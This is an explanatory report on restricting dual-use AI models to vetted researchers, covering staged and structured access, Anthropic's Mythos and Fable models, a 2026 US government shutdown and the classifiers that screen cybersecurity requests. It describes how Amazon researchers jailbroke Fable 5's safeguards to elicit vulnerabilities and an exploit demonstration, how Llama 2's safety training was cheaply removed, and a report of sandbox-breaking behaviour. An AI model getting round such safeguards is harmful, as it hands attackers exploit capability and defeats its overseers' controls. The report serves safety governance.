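# Restricted research access to dual-use AI systems after general use is limited

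## What does it mean to restrict an AI system but keep it available for research?

Under restricted research access, a developer or government closes an AI system to the general public but keeps it open to approved people and organisations. This applies to dual-use systems, which can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. In 2026, AI companies and the US government used such arrangements for models with strong capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. The practice is older than those models, and some of its vocabulary dates from a 2019 argument over a text generator.

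### A dual-use task

Finding a flaw in software is a good example of dual use. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave a new model called Claude Mythos Preview the source code of various programs and asked it, in effect, to find a security vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then reported either no bug or a bug with steps to reproduce it and a demonstration of how to exploit it. One report described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since fixed it.

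A maintainer needs everything in that report. Without the steps to reproduce the fault, they cannot easily tell whether the flaw is real or confirm that a repair worked. An attacker wants the same steps, for use on machines that nobody has patched yet, so the harm depends on who has them and whether the repair comes first. The wait for a repair can be long. When Carlini and colleagues published in April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities they had found were still unpatched.

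Developers may not be able to train a model to repair flaws without also making it able to exploit them. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for either skill. According to Carlini and colleagues, both came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Screening requests also has limits. Anthropic uses safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block some of them, but these treat a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

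A developer that has to treat all users alike can give a capability only to everyone or to no one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this choice the dual-use dilemma, a phrase from Miller and Selgelid's 2007 work on the life sciences. Restricted access is an attempt to avoid the dilemma by treating users differently.

### Release, withholding and withdrawal

General release means making a model available to any ordinary customer. A developer withholds a model if it decides before launch not to release it to the public, and withdraws a model if it ends general access after release. Either decision can be combined with restricted access, which lets approved people or organisations use the model under conditions that the provider or a government sets.

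Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, announcing in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Two months later, after a US government directive, Anthropic withdrew a different model, Claude Fable 5, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, from all customers.

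Anthropic could do that because its customers never held a copy of either model. They sent requests to a server, and Anthropic could end their access by no longer answering. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that after release a host can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke an account, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer loses all of these powers over each downloaded copy. Those copies will keep running even if the developer takes down the download page and changes the licence.

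People who have a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

Even when a model is hosted, withdrawing it only prevents new answers. Someone who obtained a bug report the day before a shutdown still has it afterward.

### Research with a model and research on a model

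"Available for research" can mean available for research with a model or for research on it. Research with a model uses it as a tool to study something else, such as a codebase or a disease. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) gives the example of a team at MIT that used AI to identify halicin, a new antibiotic compound. Research on a model studies what the model itself can do and whether its safeguards hold.

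A single project can both use a model and study it, as when Carlini and colleagues repaired software while measuring Mythos Preview. They had a good reason to combine the two, because a flaw that nobody knew about cannot have been in the model's training data, so finding one is evidence of ability rather than memory. Most projects mainly do one or the other, though, and the access they need depends on which.

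Someone doing research with a model needs the relevant capability unblocked, and needs to use it heavily over a long period. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. A security team doing this kind of work has little reason to examine the model's internals.

Research on a model may aim to examine its internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and examine the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model on new data (fine-tuning). Evaluators also need information about how the developer built and tested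 the model, and enough time to do their work. For example, the evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

Safeguards are a particular problem for evaluators because when a classifier blocks an answer, they learn only that it works on that request, not whether the model could have given a harmful answer. Charnock and colleagues therefore discuss giving evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, with the classifiers switched off. They also acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use this version to help carry out a cyberattack. There are few evaluators, but they can need more dangerous access than a working security team does.

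A developer can therefore serve one group well and the other badly. A company with months of access to Mythos Preview through an ordinary interface can secure its own products but can't verify Anthropic's claims about the model's inner workings. An outside evaluator with a week of white-box access can check those claims but is poorly placed to secure products. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, also treats evaluators and cybersecurity defenders as separate groups, and adds governments as a third group with its own claim to access.

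### From staged release to structured access

OpenAI met an early form of the problem in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. In May it said that it would use staged release from then on, publishing a family of models gradually, from small to large, so that people could study each one before the next appeared. It would also give selected researchers the larger versions early, which it called partnership-based sharing.

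OpenAI released versions with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion parameters to the public over nine months. In August it named four partners that were studying the full model, which was still unreleased. Cornell University was testing how easily generated disinformation persuades people, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was examining it for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was working on detecting its output. OpenAI said the results could change its release plan.

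Research from Cornell and Middlebury informed OpenAI's decision to release the full GPT-2 model. Cornell's survey participants gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead. More worryingly, Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI still published the full model, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

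It is hard to credit the delay with that result, because by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger models before November. Staging clearly provided time and led to a body of outside research, but it could not give OpenAI control over the models, since every stage was a download that OpenAI could not take back.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from this weakness. He classes GPT-2's release as "selective disclosure", because OpenAI chose which files to share but could not control what happened to them afterwards. Limiting model size was also a crude control, since the smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at the risky tasks. His alternative treats a model as both information, in the form of a file that people can copy and inspect, and a tool that people can use. A developer can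 let people use the tool for some purposes without giving them the file.

Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. It needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building a copy. Both are much easier to apply when the model stays on the developer's servers. His main example was OpenAI's next model, GPT-3. Users reached it through an interface, and OpenAI approved applications built on it and could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

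Shevlane also thought outside researchers could study a model under these conditions. A researcher could send the developer a program that analyses the model's internals, and the developer could run it and return the results. The researcher would learn how the model works without receiving a copy of it.

He argues against relying on disclosure because users of "how-to" information either know too little to use it at all or know enough to use it for anything. The argument is convincing for model files, but it also applies to a model's answers. The OpenBSD report was how-to information, and it would have left the server as soon as a user received it. Structured access protects the model but leaves the same difficulty with each answer, which is why it matters so much in the 2026 arrangements who receives the answers.

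Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, offered a map of the options where Shevlane had recommended one. Her gradient has six levels:

1. fully closed
2. gradual or staged release
3. hosted access, usually through a simple web interface
4. access through a programming interface (API), which lets users connect their own software
5. downloadable
6. fully open, with training data and all other components included

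Releasing a system more openly makes outside audits and community research easier but makes risks harder to control. At several levels of release, a developer can also gate access, meaning limit it to selected people. Solaiman considered gating unreliable for downloads, because approved users can pass the files on. She also recorded the failure of a staged release in 2022, when the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company first offered it as a hosted service.

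*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) objects to describing access as a spectrum from closed to open. The description suggests that usefulness and risk rise steadily along the spectrum, when they may depend on the particular combination of access and user. Solaiman herself later separated release from access, since a component may be available to everybody but usable by few. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download but which took at least $200,000 worth of processors to run. Many university groups may find it easier to apply for access to a hosted model than to run a downloadable one of that size.

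### Five choices

Kembery and colleagues define the governance of model access as deciding which groups should have which styles of access to which aspects of a model, and under what circumstances. For a restricted model, this means settling who gets access, which capabilities they can use, how their use is monitored, who makes these decisions, and how access ends or widens.

It is best to decide together who gets access to a restricted system and what kind of access they get. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose a grid that pairs user groups, from governments to the general public, with types of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. The developer judges the risks and benefits of each pairing. A university laboratory might be safe to trust with one type of access but not another. The grid is useful only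 if its categories are well defined. Kembery and Reed noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted.

A developer that monitors use can admit people it cannot fully vet, because it can catch misuse that the application form did not reveal. But monitoring reduces privacy. A security researcher's prompts may describe unpatched flaws in a client's systems, and a biologist's may contain unpublished results. Shevlane thought developers could monitor use in ways that protect privacy, but he listed this among the questions that still needed work.

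Toh and Jain describe three options for who decides the terms of access. Developers can set the terms themselves, which is quick but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries more authority but is slower or less precise. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which an independent evaluation body certifies which level of access suits which system. RUSI also asks what recourse an applicant has after a refusal, a question that applies to all three options.

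The last choice is the easiest to postpone, but Kembery and Reed want developers to commit in advance to the conditions under which they will grant or revoke access. OpenAI did something like this in August 2019, when it said that it expected to publish the full GPT-2 within months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. Anthropic has also loosened its restrictions on its cybersecurity models in steps. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with organisations that Anthropic had selected, and in October the company opened an expanded programme with three tiers of permission, to which qualifying security teams can apply. Anthropic can still reverse this expansion because the models remain on servers, which would not be possible if it had published the weights.

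## What happened when Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026?

Claude Fable 5 had been open to the public for less than four days when a US government order led Anthropic to switch it off. Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, went offline at the same time. Both models were back by 1 July, but some partners who had used Mythos were still waiting for access.

| Date (2026) | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
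|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches both models | General public | A small number of vetted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | The department exempts a list of organisations | None | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | The department lifts its controls | None | The listed US organisations |
| 1 July | Anthropic reopens Fable 5 | General public | The listed US organisations |

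### The launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some partners in Project Glasswing. Only the safeguards therefore kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

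Anthropic expected people to attack the models' safeguards, and in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers then spent thousands of hours trying to break them, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. None found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unblocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic had warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

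A source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company went further, telling Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

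### Amazon's report and the order

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

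Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, and that the only reason mentioned was a "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to obtain an individual licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

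### Why an order about nationality became a total shutdown

Lutnick's letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States. But under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, called a deemed export, even within the United States. Checking users' locations would not have been enough, because the restriction also covered a French engineer visiting San Francisco. To keep serving anyone, Anthropic would have had to separate its users by nationality. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

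Even for Mythos 5, where Anthropic knew which organisations had access, it would have needed to know the nationality of each person using the model. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, pointed out in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that security companies depend on staff from many countries. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

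The government may have wanted a total shutdown anyway. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed US official, that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. This account fits the 1 p.m. call, when the government had demanded removal outright. A developer that had already verified its users' nationality could perhaps have kept a domestic service running under the letter's terms, but that probably would not have satisfied the administration.

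Anthropic's other models stayed online, and some partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that several companies told Bloomberg they could still use it, and that Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed this officially. Other Glasswing participants, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access after the order. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether someone chose which partners kept the older model or whether those cut off had already moved to Mythos 5.

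### The government's concern

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic complained that his letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. These accounts may both be true, since Lutnick could have named a danger without explaining how a jailbreak of Fable 5 would cause it.

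Officials did not consider other companies' models a national security threat, one told Axios, because those models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On the day of the order, an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

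This argument is stronger than critics of the order tended to acknowledge. If Mythos-level abilities are uniquely dangerous, it matters less how minor Amazon's examples were. Outsiders had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of launch, and officials could reasonably wonder how far the next attempt would go.

Officials were also unhappy with how Anthropic had responded. One accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on. Timing added to the tension,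 because on 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government testing of advanced models, and the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case.

Trust had already suffered over Glasswing's membership. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the *Washington Post*, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

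That dispute helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak does not explain. The partners who had Mythos 5 were supposed to have its cybersecurity abilities, so they did not need a jailbreak to use them. A government worried about Mythos 5 would mainly worry about who the partners were.

### Anthropic's comparison tests

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It tested less capable models on the same vulnerabilities, and many of them found the flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. It concluded that Amazon's technique had exposed only routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked as a precaution, and no abilities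 unique to Mythos.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but two outside experts reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that normal defenders would ask. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Fox Business gave a much more alarming account, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. That account is hard to reconcile with what Moussouris and Stamos described.

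The comparison is less informative about what Fable 5 might have done next. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and previously known, so they could have been in any of the models' training data. A weaker model that matches Fable 5 on known flaws might not match it on new ones, where Mythos-class models are supposed to stand out. The tests also do not show how much a skilled attacker could have achieved with the same technique. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests, but Axios did not report the results.

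I would put it this way: Anthropic had a strong answer to the report and a weaker one to the worry behind it.

### The security industry objects

Stamos, by then chief product officer at the AI security company Corridor, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It went to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 people had signed by that evening, including security leaders at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the total at nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

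Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, but only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such proofs into fully autonomous attack chains. Fable 5 could not take the whole Linux kernel and find every security bug in it, and Amazon had not claimed that it could.

Alex Stamos became blunter as the shutdown went on. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis, and that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do", according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. But in Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on why the US should lift its Fable and Mythos*, he said Amazon had done nothing wrong in investigating the model.

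The critics' two main points are slightly in tension. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi can do everything in Amazon's report, a defender who lost Fable 5 could use one of them for the same work. According to the letter, Fable 5 had also been blocking so many security requests that security professionals were joking about its guardrails on launch day. The complaint that the withdrawal harmed defenders is much stronger for Mythos 5. Gloster told Bloomberg Government that companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and she thought the order shortened the time they had to prepare before attackers caught up.

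The argument that other models are just as capable could also lead someone more nervous about AI to favour restricting more models. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week. He took this as a reason to strengthen defences instead of policing a particular model. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the email security company Sublime Security, told Bloomberg Government that access to Mythos did not necessarily need restricting yet, but that a time might come when models could do serious harm to US companies.

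### What changed before the models returned

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The US official who spoke to Axios said they wanted to prove that the company had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning further changes. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, said the changes were not good enough. Anthropic made more, and various agency heads gradually approved them. The original order had involved much less consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

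The main technical change was a new safety classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique and is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist a different one. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

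It is unclear how much the fix improved safety. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. Someone who wanted only what was in Amazon's report might still get it from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the fix mostly restored the intended boundary around Fable 5. That still has some value, because attackers may be able to build on a technique that gets a little way past a safeguard.

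According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the US official's account that CAISI had rejected an earlier round of changes. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted this gap closed. If Anthropic's report is accurate, CAISI's praise for the old safeguards makes the shutdown harder to justify on technical grounds alone.

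Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share its new safeguards for independent testing.
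- It will set up dedicated teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic describes the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Government testers had already worked with the company for nearly two years and had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The commitments are promises by one company, and Anthropic argued that regulation should make such rules binding on all frontier developers.

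Despite earlier testing, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The government might have scored it differently, but the two sides would at least have been arguing about specific criteria.

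### Who returned first

On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations named in an annex to a new letter to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number at more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic said they "operate and defend critical infrastructure". *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month. The first group to regain access was therefore probably much smaller than the original one.

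The new letter also exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations, so Anthropic could restore access to a whole organisation without checking each person's nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time".

The government therefore had the final say over who was on the list. This was a real change from April, when Glasswing began and Anthropic picked its partners and coordinated with security agencies. It is less clear who proposed the names or how officials assessed them. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) noted the next day that the administration had not revealed its criteria. OpenAI faced a similar arrangement on the same day as Anthropic, when it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners approved by the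 government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he supported extensive safety testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users around the world the next day. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had come back five days before Fable 5, but to far fewer users. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that this repeated Anthropic's own sequence of selected partners first and then the public.

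The order makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than they trusted the safeguards. They could decide who used Mythos 5, but almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5, so there they had to rely on the safeguards, which Amazon had called into question. Another explanation is that Fable 5 needed a new classifier, which took time to build and test. The two explanations are compatible, because the classifier would have been much less urgent if Fable 5 had also been limited to a short list of known users.

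When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when Glasswing's foreign partners and remaining US partners could have Mythos 5. For the foreign partners, the outcome was therefore not quite the return to the status quo that Bove described. A European security team that Anthropic had vetted for Mythos might still have been waiting for access on 1 July, when any member of the public in Europe could use Fable 5.

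## How can one model be offered to the public and to vetted researchers on different terms?

A developer can give both groups the same model and place most of the restrictions outside it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. They differ only in the safeguards Anthropic runs around those weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current pair.

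### One request, two answers

Suppose a hospital's security engineer is worried about a network device whose manufacturer will not share the source code. She has only the compiled program, the machine-readable form that runs on the device, and she asks the model to look for vulnerabilities in it. She has a good reason, but her request is ambiguous because attackers often lack their target's source code too, and Anthropic regards searching compiled programs as more commonly an offensive technique.

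If she sends the request to Fable 5.1, it goes through two checks. First, a probe examines the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The probe screens all traffic and passes whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a language model trained as a classifier. The classifier then assesses the exchange, and the two results together determine whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that the model carries out in many steps by itself, because widespread abuse would depend on those.

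The safeguards are designed to block this request. On most interfaces, it then goes to the older Opus 4.8, which is called fallback, and the engineer sees a notice of the switch. She may still get a useful answer, but its quality is limited by what Opus 4.8 can do.

If the hospital had approval to use Mythos 5.1 for security work, she could send the same request to the same model weights without that block, and the stronger model would do the search. Approval for one field does not have to lift the safeguards for the other. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to let some biologists use the model without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

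Because the weights are the same, any gap in performance between the two versions comes from the safeguards. The safeguards lower the model's score even on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general coding test, where it scored 55.8% as Fable 5.1 and 60.9% as Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. On cybersecurity tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like the older Opus 4.8.

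### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Soon after Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should and should not block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual uses include penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits.
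- Low-risk dual uses lean towards defence, such as finding flaws that other available models can already find.
- Benign uses include debugging, installing patches and responding to an attack.

Fable's classifiers should block the first two categories and allow the last. Vetting matters most for high-risk dual use, because a professional with a signed contract and a criminal may type the same request. Anthropic said it expected to keep blocking this work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to known good actors.

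Anthropic would like to allow most low-risk requests, but a classifier cannot perfectly separate them from harmful ones. Anthropic therefore sets the classifier to block many requests that are probably harmless but look somewhat like harmful ones. It calls this deliberate over-blocking the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A classifier with a wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones.

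| Illustrative result | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 900 | 990 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked (false positives) | 4,995 | 39,960 |
| Harmless requests allowed | 994,005 | 959,040 |

The wide margin stops 90 more harmful requests than the narrow one but also blocks 34,965 more harmless ones, or about 390 for each additional harmful request stopped. Harmful requests are so rare that most blocks affect innocent users at either setting. About one block in seven is correct with the narrow margin, and about one in 41 with the wide margin.

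Whether that is a good trade depends on what the 90 requests could do. It is a poor one if they would have produced only bug reports available elsewhere, but preventing a single working attack on a bank might justify it. Fallback also makes the wide margin less disruptive, since the 39,960 harmless requests get a weaker answer instead of none. But the harmful requests also go to Opus 4.8, so a block may deny an attacker only the extra help the blocked model could have given.

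### How the public boundary moved

At launch, Anthropic reported that fallback happened in under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The Hacker News (2026) noted that this figure includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false positive must be lower. But an average over all users is not very informative for security workers, because most users rarely ask about security. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic's later list classifies incident response as benign.

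Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. It also described this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a little misleading because part of the drop came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. The figure therefore combines improved classifier accuracy with Anthropic's decision to allow some requests it used to block.

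The new rule also uses a different kind of criterion from the one in July. Anthropic had intended to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models could not find. With Fable 5.1, anyone may have the model search source code for flaws, but the public still may not have it search compiled programs. This rule is probably much easier to enforce, since a classifier can recognise a compiled program but can hardly determine whether a rival model would have found the same bug. Its weakness is open-source software, where attackers can read the source code as easily as defenders can.

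Anthropic's tests give some support to the change. In one, the models had to find a flaw in open-source software and then develop it towards an exploit. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, a less restricted model, did so in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution, the top grade for exploitation, on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on only four. These results suggest that letting the public use Mythos 5.1 to search for flaws added little to what they could already do, and that most of the new danger came from its ability to develop exploits.

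Fable 5.1 still routes requests for exploit writing and penetration testing to Anthropic's Opus models. When the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against 24 files with known flaws, Fable 5.1 identified the vulnerabilities and sometimes wrote inputs that demonstrated them, which Anthropic permits, but it produced no working exploits. In June, Amazon's researchers had needed a workaround to make Fable 5 identify flaws, but by September any customer with source code could request this directly.

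Anthropic loosened the safeguards again in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If this reduction compounds with the earlier one, about 16% of the original blocks remain. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the first reduction in Claude Code and the second across several products.

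### How far a jailbreak reaches

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Before Fable 5's launch, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. Anthropic says it aims to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

It distinguishes jailbreaks by what they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous requests slightly beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Another reason to have a wide margin is that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still finds mostly harmless material. Anthropic put all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, in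 the minor category.

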